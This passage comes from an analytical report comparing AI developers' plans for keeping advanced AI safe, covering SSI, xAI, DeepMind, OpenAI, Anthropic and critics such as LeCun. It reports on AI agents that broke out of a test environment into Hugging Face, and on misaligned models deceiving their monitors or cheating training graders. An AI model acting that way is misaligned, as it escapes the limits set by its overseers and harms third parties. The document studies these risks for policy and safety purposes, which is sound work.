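Critics can show that Anthropic weakened its promises because every version of its policy is public, but they have no such record for a company that has never published a policy. The Future of Life Institute found no safety framework at four of the nine companies in its July 2026 index: DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in China, and Mistral in France. It found a framework at a fifth, xAI, but no sign of a meaningful safety team. The index leaves out newer laboratories, including Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), whose only stated goal is to build superintelligence.

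| Company | Safety framework | Other safety material | Evidence up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None found | No published safety research found | 3 June 2026 |
| Mistral | None found | No published safety research found | 3 June 2026 |
| Z.ai | None found | Short survey answers about monitoring its models | 3 June 2026 |
| Alibaba Cloud | None found | Four pieces of research; some disclosure of its models' tendency to misbehave | 3 June 2026 |
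| xAI | Published | Some tests for dangerous abilities | 3 June 2026 |
| SSI | None found | One sentence about keeping safety ahead of capability | 26 August 2026 |

Any of these companies may have published something since those dates.

### xAI's framework

The Institute had two main complaints about how xAI handles its thresholds. The company had no data on whether its models could automate AI research, the ability that worries many critics most, and no procedure for deciding on release after a threshold was breached. xAI could therefore cross one of its own thresholds and carry on without breaking its policy.

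Reviewers gave xAI a D for its framework. They gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no published framework, a D-, largely because of the rules Chinese companies work under. The panel therefore gave very little credit for publishing a framework that doesn't constrain the company.

The finding about xAI's safety team is less certain, because the Institute found no evidence of a team but did not establish that none exists. But xAI could easily rebut it by naming the team's leader and stating its size.

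### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. He had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which reportedly never received its promised computing power, so he had good reason to want a company that protected safety research from commercial pressure. SSI promises that protection on its website, where it says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

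SSI has raised about $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, according to an *Economist* report cited in Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 noted in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) that SSI's 2025 funding round valued the company at $32 billion, although it had no revenue or product.

SSI's published approach to safety amounts to one sentence, which says the company plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible "while making sure our safety always remains ahead." To keep that promise, SSI would need a way to measure both safety and capability, and a rule for what to do when safety falls behind, but its website describes neither. In late August 2026, 机器之心 reported that the site had long contained only a short mission statement and a recruitment link, and that SSI had published no research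 in two years.

GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* reports that Sutskever says he means "safe like nuclear safety" rather than the "trust and safety" work of internet companies. This is close to the standard Stuart Russell wants, but SSI has published no estimate of how likely its safeguards are to fail.

SSI's plan for releasing its work has also become less clear. It originally intended to release nothing until it had built superintelligence, a plan it calls a "straight shot". In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether this was still the plan, and he answered "Maybe." He saw merit in avoiding daily market competition, but he thought superintelligence might take a long time and that people would understand powerful AI only by seeing it at work. He said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance, and that this might affect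 the company's plans. Eight months later, a joint announcement by SSI and NVIDIA (2026) still described SSI as a "straight-shot" laboratory.

Patel used the example of aircraft to point out that a company that releases weaker systems first can learn from their failures. Under a strict straight shot, the first system that outsiders could examine would also be the most dangerous. Sutskever said he would release even that system gradually, but outsiders would still have no weaker version to study first.

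He also told Patel that he imagines superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old, eager to learn but without much knowledge. Copies of it would go out and learn to be programmers or doctors. If SSI builds such a system, tests before release won't cover what it learns afterwards. Patel raised the possibility that the copies would pool their knowledge, so that one model could do every job in the economy. A safety plan for such a system would have to explain how SSI would keep testing it as it learns, and when the company would stop it from learning or withdraw it.

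That problem may arise soon. In late August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported speculation that SSI had built a model that updates itself as it reads. Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, expected a launch within days. Singh's 22 October account of SSI mentions no launch.

### Other new laboratories

SSI is one of many research companies that prominent scientists have started after leaving larger firms. Singh, again citing *The Economist*, counts 29 founded over two years, with $23 billion in combined funding. Only slightly more than half had published any code, and that code was often a research demonstration, which may have nothing to do with safety.

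Not all of these companies are aiming for superintelligence. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, has raised $2 billion and wants to build AI that extends human will and judgement. That aim alone doesn't support the charge that it is pursuing superintelligence without a plan. But it intends to train frontier models, and has agreed with NVIDIA to deploy at least one gigawatt of computing systems, which is roughly the power a large nuclear reactor produces. If those models become as capable as the leading companies', the public will need the same information about them, whatever the company's stated aim.

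### What regulators require

Chinese developers work under binding national laws, local regulations, voluntary technical standards, drafts and policy guidance. The Institute gave its reviewers a summary of these rules so that they would not judge Chinese companies by the American and European practice of publishing voluntary policies.

China's binding rules mostly concern services for the public. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion. The measures don't apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, including those it deploys only internally. A governance framework that a national standards committee issued in 2024 and revised in 2025 discusses loss of control, but it is only guidance.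 Neither document requires a developer to publish a strategy for controlling superintelligence.

This gap is the best argument for the Institute's verdict that deferring entirely to government guidance is "complete passivity" as a strategy for existential safety. A company that waits for instructions has no plan for dangers its government has not yet addressed. It also knows more about its unreleased models than officials do, and may be the first to see signs of a problem.

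But binding rules have one clear advantage over voluntary frameworks, since a company can't drop a law when its competitors catch up. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C- for current harms, well above Meta's D- and the F that xAI and Mistral received. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, the three Chinese companies, all received an F for existential safety. Rules that covered today's products but not superintelligence would produce roughly this pattern. However, DeepSeek is under the same national rules and received only a D- for current harms, so regulation cannot be the whole explanation.

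"Complete passivity" also fits some of the three companies better than others. The Institute gave all three the same recommendation, word for word, but it credited Z.ai with some proactive safety research in its products and Alibaba Cloud with safety work in both the team that builds its Qwen models and its security team. It gave DeepSeek no comparable credit.

Western rules also leave gaps. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. This is different from publishing them, so a European developer such as Mistral could have a framework that regulators have read but the public has not.

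California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The law covers internal use, and a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. But the law defines large developers partly by annual revenue of more than $500 million. SSI has an office in California and billions of dollars to spend, but the requirement doesn't apply to it because it has no revenue. A company that pursues superintelligence without selling anything could therefore avoid a rule that applies to competitors with products on the market.

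### Secrecy and other reasons for silence

SSI is unusually secretive about its work. It has discouraged employees from naming the company on LinkedIn and made job candidates lock their phones in a signal-blocking container, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. When Patel asked how AI systems might learn as reliably as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely".

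SSI may be justified in keeping some technical details secret. It says it develops safety and capability together, so an explanation of why its model is safe might also show competitors how to build a powerful one. If those competitors were less careful, publishing it could make everyone less safe. But SSI could say who has the authority to stop a training run, or what test result would lead it to stop one, without revealing how its models learn.

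SSI has also shown that it can share its research in confidence. Nvidia invested after getting what it called "rare access" to SSI's "closely guarded research". SSI could give an independent safety reviewer similar access, and the reviewer could publish a conclusion without the technical details. Nvidia's approval is a poor substitute for such a review because Nvidia is an investor and will supply the chips for SSI's expansion.

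SSI could reasonably have argued in 2024 that it had no product to assess, since it may not have had a model worth testing. That defence is much weaker now that the company plans to increase its computing power tenfold. The main danger from a straight shot to superintelligence would also arise inside the company, before there were any customers. A company can describe its approach without a finished product. The start-up Conjecture has worked on "Cognitive Emulation", which Singh describes as a design meant to limit AI systems' abilities and make their reasoning understandable to people. Conjecture specialises in alignment, though, and may have less to lose by explaining its ideas.

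Anyone can examine the models that a company releases openly, which is an advantage over a company like SSI, whose models outsiders have had no chance to test. But outsiders can't learn from a downloaded model what the developer is building next or what would make the developer hold that next model back. They also begin testing only after the release, when it is too late to recall the model.

Mistral may have a simpler reason for not publishing a strategy. The Institute reports that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it. The charge of hypocrisy doesn't apply to a company that never said its technology could end humanity. But Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to hold back models that are too risky. Its leaders could remain doubtful and still say which model abilities would change their minds, as Holden Karnofsky's case for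 if-then commitments suggests.

### Telling silence from inaction

How much a company's silence reveals depends on how likely it would be to mention a strategy if it had one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of all developers have an internal strategy, and that 60% of those would say so in a survey. A company without one never claims to have one. The chance that a silent company has a strategy is then:

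(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%

If only 10% of companies with a strategy would mention it, silence lowers the chance that a company has one only from 50% to about 47%. SSI keeps nearly everything secret, so its silence about safety is weak evidence of what it is doing. xAI's silence is stronger evidence because the company answered the Institute's survey in earlier years and could have used the 2026 survey to describe its safety team.

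Better evidence would come from people who have seen the work. A regulator or auditor could confirm that a strategy exists and say what it covers without publishing it. Former employees could describe how many people worked on safety and whether they got the computing power they needed, as OpenAI's did after the Superalignment team broke up. A company could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its strategy, a short code calculated from the text. If it later released the document, anyone could use the code to check that the text hadn't changed. Z.ai, which says it has a strategy, could do this now.

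## What the leading developers say their plan is

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each described how they hope to keep very capable AI safe. Each would train its models to behave well, add safeguards in case the training fails, and use what it learns from one model to prepare for the next. Meta has published much less. Its safety framework now covers loss of control, but the Future of Life Institute found no strategy behind it.

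### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

DeepMind's safety researchers have published the most detailed technical account. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides the severe harms AGI could cause into four areas. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. Mistakes are harms the system causes without realising it, and structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

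Their approach to misuse works much like a safety framework. The developer would test early for dangerous abilities, then guard the model against theft, restrict who can use it, monitor its use and train it to refuse harmful requests.

The first line of defence against misalignment is to train an aligned model. As in OpenAI's 2023 plan, AI systems would help people judge work too difficult to judge alone, for example by pointing out flaws in one another's answers. The researchers call this amplified oversight. They would also train the model on difficult situations to make it more likely to behave well in unfamiliar ones.

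The second line of defense protects people if the first has failed. The developer treats the model like an employee who might be a spy, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

Suppose training produces a misaligned model one time in ten, and the safeguards miss one misaligned model in ten. If the failures are independent, both happen about one time in a hundred. But a model that can mislead the people training it may also be good at misleading its monitors, so the rate at which both fail could be much closer to one in ten.

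Shah and colleagues also assume that progress will be roughly continuous, with general ability rising without sudden large jumps as developers add computing power and research effort. If they are right, tests on each model give some warning about the next. However, they accept that AI systems may speed up AI research, so progress could be smooth relative to effort and still happen very quickly. A developer might get all the intermediate models it hoped to learn from but have only a few weeks to study each one.

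"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" has 30 authors, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, so it is more than the private opinion of a few junior researchers. But it is still a research agenda. It describes methods that need more work, only briefly outlines how a developer might combine them into a safety case, and doesn't commit Google to waiting until the methods are ready.

The company's safety framework covers decisions about particular models but is vague about who makes them. When a model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve the response, according to a passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong. The framework names three councils as examples, joined by "and/or". An outsider can't tell from this which council could stop a model, or whether one council's objection would be enough.

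### OpenAI's principles and safety cases

OpenAI used to think of AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It therefore hopes to make each system safe by learning from the one before, which depends on much the same assumption as DeepMind's approach.

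OpenAI's principles include embracing uncertainty, layering defences, seeking safety methods that improve as models become more capable, keeping humans in control, and sharing the work of safety with people outside the company. These are sensible aims, but they leave most decisions open. For example, a developer could cite uncertainty about how a model will behave as a reason to release it and find out, or as a reason to hold it back.

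Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thought the document was very good if one accepted its assumptions, several of which he strongly disputed. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which does not represent the institute's official view, welcomed the document but objected to both OpenAI's strategy and how the company communicated it.

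OpenAI became much more specific about its plan after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds.

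OpenAI's use of safety cases is unusual. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as an argument about deploying a system, but OpenAI wants the argument earlier, while the model is still changing. This timing is better for catching a danger that could arise inside the company, but a case that was sound at the start of a training run may no longer hold by the end, when the model is more capable.

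According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines have three pillars:

- Alignment training: developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating. People and AI agents would check the training tasks, and the graders would penalise attempts to exploit them. Developers would also track whether the model can tell that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
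- Containment: the model should be unable to reach systems outside its training environment. Developers would repeatedly try to find gaps before the model does.
- Monitoring: developers should notice harmful actions quickly enough to pause a run before it does damage, and keep records that nobody can alter afterwards.

One of the guidelines protects the monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning step by step, which can reveal plans to cheat. If automated graders also saw this reasoning, the model might learn to write whatever earned a good grade, so OpenAI would hide the reasoning from them.

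ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that under the guidelines, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would reflect this. Developers would also need to be able to trace where a misaligned model's output had gone, because the model might have written another model's training data or graded its work, and withdrawing the misaligned model would not undo that influence.

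These proposals partly address the complaint that OpenAI's plans are too vague to act on. They do less to make the plans binding, because everyone with a veto works for the company. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because AI develops complex new behaviour at each level of capability. Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he didn't know whether the proposals would be enough, but that fully carrying them out would put developers "miles ahead" of where they were.

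The September guidelines did not cover the use of models after training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. OpenAI relies heavily on containment during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". As a model gains more access to the outside world, the company depends more on alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system. The reviews must therefore show that alignment, monitoring and the other controls are together strong enough to make up for the weaker containment.

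### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI's position on superintelligence has also become stricter. In November 2025, the company wrote that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, according to Das's *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (2025). A year later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The change from "deploy" to "build" matters because a system could escape control before its developer released it.

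According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Jakub Pachocki laid the groundwork for OpenAI's capability thresholds in an essay on 22 November, in which he asked developers to agree on common measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before each threshold. OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should eventually exceed human intelligence.

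Perplexity, the main measure OpenAI proposes for the thresholds, has problems that the company partly admits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, reports Pachocki's acknowledgement that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories. The scores also do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more capable without its perplexity changing. OpenAI calculates its published scores with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. The other evaluations that OpenAI would use alongside perplexity are therefore very important, but the company has yet to say which results on them would mark a threshold.

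### Anthropic's scenarios, bumpers and risk reports

In "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023), Anthropic planned for three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods of training models to behave well are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, alignment is achievable but takes substantial scientific and engineering work. In the pessimistic one, nobody can reliably align systems more capable than people, and Anthropic's job is to gather evidence of this and persuade the world not to build them.

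This is a sensible way to prepare for an uncertain future, including one in which alignment fails. But to use it, Anthropic has to know which scenario it is in. That could be difficult if misaligned models learn to pass its tests. Acting on the pessimistic scenario would also require other developers to believe Anthropic's evidence.

In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, Sam Bowman argues that developers can learn to catch and fix misalignment even if they can't prevent it. He compares his approach to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Under his proposal, a developer trains a model, then checks it for misalignment with several different methods. If any of them finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier point in training and tries again. The developer keeps monitoring the model after release and may return to an earlier stage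 if a problem appears.

How well this works depends on how often training goes wrong. If half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, and the checks catch 90% of those without rejecting any good ones, the chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

If 90% of attempts go wrong, the chance rises to about 47% with the same checks. Bumpers are therefore most useful when alignment is only moderately difficult, or when developers learn enough from each failure to improve the next attempt. They could do harm if developers changed the training until the warning signs disappeared without removing the cause. Bowman wrote the essay about early AGI systems, so relying on the approach for superintelligence would need further argument.

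Anthropic has also practised assessing the danger from its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models deployed by summer 2025 acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

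*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes a six-month analysis that needed information from hundreds of people and covered nine ways in which a model might cause catastrophic harm. Bowman found that developers could not make an adequate case for today's models with the usual approach of showing that a model lacks dangerous abilities, is aligned or is under control. If developers start to release models every few weeks, a six-month analysis will be out of date before it is finished, unless they can reuse most of it.

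Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has called for a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out the safety work the company intends to do, and a Risk Report, in which it assesses the dangers from its models. These documents make Anthropic's approach easier to follow than it was in 2023. But the company could miss a Roadmap goal without having to stop, since its duty to delay depends largely on what competitors are doing.

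### Amodei's case for slowing down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that better safety research would not be enough and that developers must also slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). He had thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone effectively or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying them. He wrote that researchers can learn plenty from current models.

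Amodei had changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He committed unilaterally only to the first step. He said some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

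Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would use the time for alignment, testing, more careful operations and research into what happens inside models. These are reasonable priorities, but alignment could still be unsolved after a year of research, and a schedule alone doesn't specify what the companies should do then.

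The proposal also has conditions. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei does not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies. He supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and better protecting models against theft and unauthorised copying. If those measures failed and China caught up, his case for slowing down would be weaker, even if the models were no safer.

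Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also accept outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he also said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Companies could still use those capabilities internally. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concluded that neither man had fully endorsed Amodei's plan.

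Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis also supported the proposal. The governments it depends on did not. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. So the companies broadly agreed on the first step but had no realistic way, at that point, to complete the third.

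### What would start a slowdown, and who would end it

The obvious objection to calls for a slowdown is that companies can support one without agreeing on when it should start, what would end it or who would decide. Amodei went some way towards answering this on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in detail:

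1. Developers would have to assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
2. A government body or an approved outsider would test and audit models, and the authorities could block release, training or internal use if the risk to society was unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
4. A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
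5. Models at a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities could stop their training or deployment.

The fourth principle, the most precise, is meant to stop AI systems from building a rapid series of successors with no people involved. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. People would have time to study each model before it helped build another. The rule wouldn't limit how much more capable each generation could be, so a company could still make a very large jump in one generation.

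Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which by the same reasoning would allow about 26 generations a year. During the wait, staff can use the new model for safety and security research if the company judges it safe for internal use. Anthropic has also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027. It says it will delay further if its security and alignment work is not good enough by then, but the company itself will decide whether it is. Smaller research projects are continuing in the meantime.

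The proposals differ in how much they settle:

| Proposal | What triggers it | What allows work to continue | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety cases for training | A frontier reinforcement learning run | A safety case that none of the reviewers vetoes | Senior managers at OpenAI |
| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | Capability thresholds at levels not yet set | Proof of sufficient safeguards, starting with monitoring | Left open |
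| Amodei's waiting period | A much more capable frontier model | 60 to 90 days, unless extended | A government agency |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic's wish to improve security and alignment | Enough improvement by January 2027 | Anthropic |

Anthropic has become more willing over the year to give governments a veto. Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that laws should start with transparency, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted governments to be able to intervene in the deployment of dangerous systems, and by November he wanted them to be able to intervene in training and internal use too.

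OpenAI took a different view in June. It wanted the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but "not to approve or block deployments", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. OpenAI's November essay doesn't say what role governments should have in enforcing limits on superintelligence. So the two companies that talk most about slowing down haven't agreed on who could make them slow down. They plan to set up a standards body with Google by early 2027, which might settle some technical questions, but the companies would also have to agree to obey it.

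Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that safety experts thought his proposal would fail to prevent the most dangerous advances, but acknowledges that it is more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

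Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models after September. Anthropic released two in November. The companies say they intend to moderate the pace, not stop, which is consistent with what Amodei wrote. But it is difficult to tell from outside whether they are slowing down, because without an agreed measure of the normal pace, a company can describe almost any delay as a slowdown.

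### The "Race to the Top"

In his second essay, Amodei also comes closest to replying directly to the charge that Anthropic has no plan. He argues that developers can make the risk of disaster very small through careful training, good safeguards and a willingness to hold models back, so he rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds. He founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could also improve the rest of the industry, a process he calls the "Race to the Top".

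For example, when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the effect is stronger when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

This theory has some support, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks soon after Anthropic did. But companies can copy weaker commitments as easily as stronger ones, and several have weakened their promises to pause. The theory is also mainly about influence. Even if every company adopted Anthropic's best practices, they could all still lack a method for aligning superintelligence.

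Amodei addresses that possibility briefly, in brackets. He believes that AI can be built safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise is broader than the one in the current Responsible Scaling Policy because it applies whatever rivals do. But it relies entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and Amodei doesn't say there what evidence would change their minds.

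## The case that detailed plans are premature

Dario Amodei could reply that he can't yet say what evidence would make Anthropic stop, because nobody knows how a superintelligent system will be designed. A company that wrote down every step today would be basing its plan mostly on guesses about that design.

Such a plan could do harm as well as waste effort. Suppose a developer had promised in 2023 to take the seemingly sensible precaution of penalising its models for any sign of bad intentions in their written reasoning. Keeping that promise could have ruined one of its best ways of catching a misaligned model, and OpenAI now recommends hiding the reasoning from automated graders. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem when it found that the science of testing could not support the safety margin it had promised.

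Governments face the same difficulty, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. They also have to plan without knowing how fast AI will advance. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that by 2030 progress will have slowed, continued at its recent pace or accelerated dramatically.

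### LeCun's turbojets

Yann LeCun, who spent 12 years at Meta and shared the 2018 Turing Award, thinks it is too early to design safety measures for superintelligence. In 2023, according to TechSpot, he compared the task to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and wrote of the urgent need to control AI systems much smarter than people, LeCun replied that researchers first needed some idea of how to design a system smarter than a house cat. *Un pionier al Inteligenței Artificiale spune că AI rivalizează cu animalele de companie*, a Romanian article based on a Wall Street Journal profile, reports the exchange.

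LeCun argues that engineers make a particular design safe by refining its parts. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he says that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but building a reliable one takes real expertise. Making airliners very safe took decades. On this view, people who write safety plans for superintelligence are still at the stage of imagining failures.

Yann LeCun has set his comparison between AI and jet aircraft in different years. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a version set in 1920. CoinGeek reports one set in the mid-1920s, along with his view that the debate on existential risk is "very premature". In TIME, he imagines someone in 1960 putting a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it, which he calls stupid. The year matters because someone in 1920 could have said almost nothing useful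 about jet engines, but by 1960 everyone knew that an aircraft needed test flights before it carried passengers.

The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, supports LeCun in one respect and his critics in another. In January 1954 a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean, and the airline stopped flying the model. It resumed flights in March, before investigators had found the cause, and in April a second Comet broke up. Investigators then repeatedly pressurised a fuselage in a water tank until it split, and concluded that metal fatigue was to blame. No planner in 1930 could have named that fault, but even one who knew nothing about jet engines could have written a rule that when an aircraft breaks up for unknown reasons, the others stay on the ground until someone finds out why.

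LeCun still expects the design of AI systems to change. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain, but that this will take "a few conceptual breakthroughs". He thinks language models can't plan properly, and he proposes instead a system that learns an abstract model of the world and uses it to predict the results of its actions. If he is right, safety plans that depend on reading a language model's written reasoning may be useless for the systems that matter most. He has a commercial interest in being right, because his company, AMI Labs, is working on the alternative.

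The forum post says LeCun agrees with many safety researchers that language models, which produce text one piece at a time, are uncontrollable, but doesn't think they are powerful enough to be a threat. His lack of concern therefore depends on a forecast of how capable these models will become, and the leading developers are betting that the forecast is wrong.

Yann LeCun has not softened his position since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He told Fortune he had no worries at all about extinction, according to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026). He blamed the break-in on a badly designed test environment and called such incidents entirely preventable. His explanation is a good reason not to treat the incident as proof that AI is uncontrollable. But if competent engineers could have prevented it, OpenAI could have planned for it without knowing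 anything about the design of superintelligence.

LeCun worries more that large companies will use talk of danger to shut out smaller rivals. On 22 November he accused Amodei of exaggerating risks so that governments would outlaw open models, according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*. Amodei has said Anthropic never advocated such a ban. Even so, LeCun's suspicion is a reason to check who benefits from each rule in a safety plan.

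### Learning from each release

OpenAI argues that if AI progress is gradual, the current system is the best guide to the next. Under what it calls iterative deployment, the company releases a system, watches how people use and misuse it, fixes what goes wrong and applies the lessons to the next one. In 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for months, but it now regards that kind of caution as suited to a world in which AGI arrives suddenly and developers can only practice for it.

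Part of this case is well supported. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring how vulnerable a country is to advanced AI, points out that testing a model before release has limited power to predict risk, because the danger also depends on how many people use the model, what other software they connect it to and how they behave. A company can't learn all of that before release, however detailed its plan.

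But the same limitation makes release riskier. If tests predict harm poorly, a company may discover that a model is dangerous only after it has hurt people. Iterative deployment works best when early failures are small and visible and the company has time to correct them before it builds a more capable model. It also provides little protection against dangers that arise inside the company before release.

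OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in shows both the strength and the drawback of learning by experience. Within about three months, the company had published far more specific guidelines on training than it had before. But some of the harm fell on another company, and OpenAI could have known without the break-in that a test environment might have holes.

A company that learns as it goes also has to say beforehand which results would make it hold back the next system. Otherwise, it can treat any failure as a useful lesson and continue.

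### Resilience instead of a plan for superintelligence

LeCun has said there is "nothing qualitatively different" between AI and earlier technological revolutions, according to Fortune (2026). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more careful version of that case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that governments should not build policy around superintelligence. They don't use "normal" to mean trivial. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says AI may be as transformative as electricity, but that its effects will take decades because organisations change slowly. He also calls existential threats a valid concern.

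The strongest argument that detailed plans are premature is that a defence against one future can make another worse. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, governments can watch them more easily. But those companies gain power, and a flaw in one model can affect every product that relies on it. Open models spread power and give more people the tools to defend themselves, but they would make a dangerous superintelligence harder to contain. A government that committed to either policy could do serious damage if it guessed wrong about the future.

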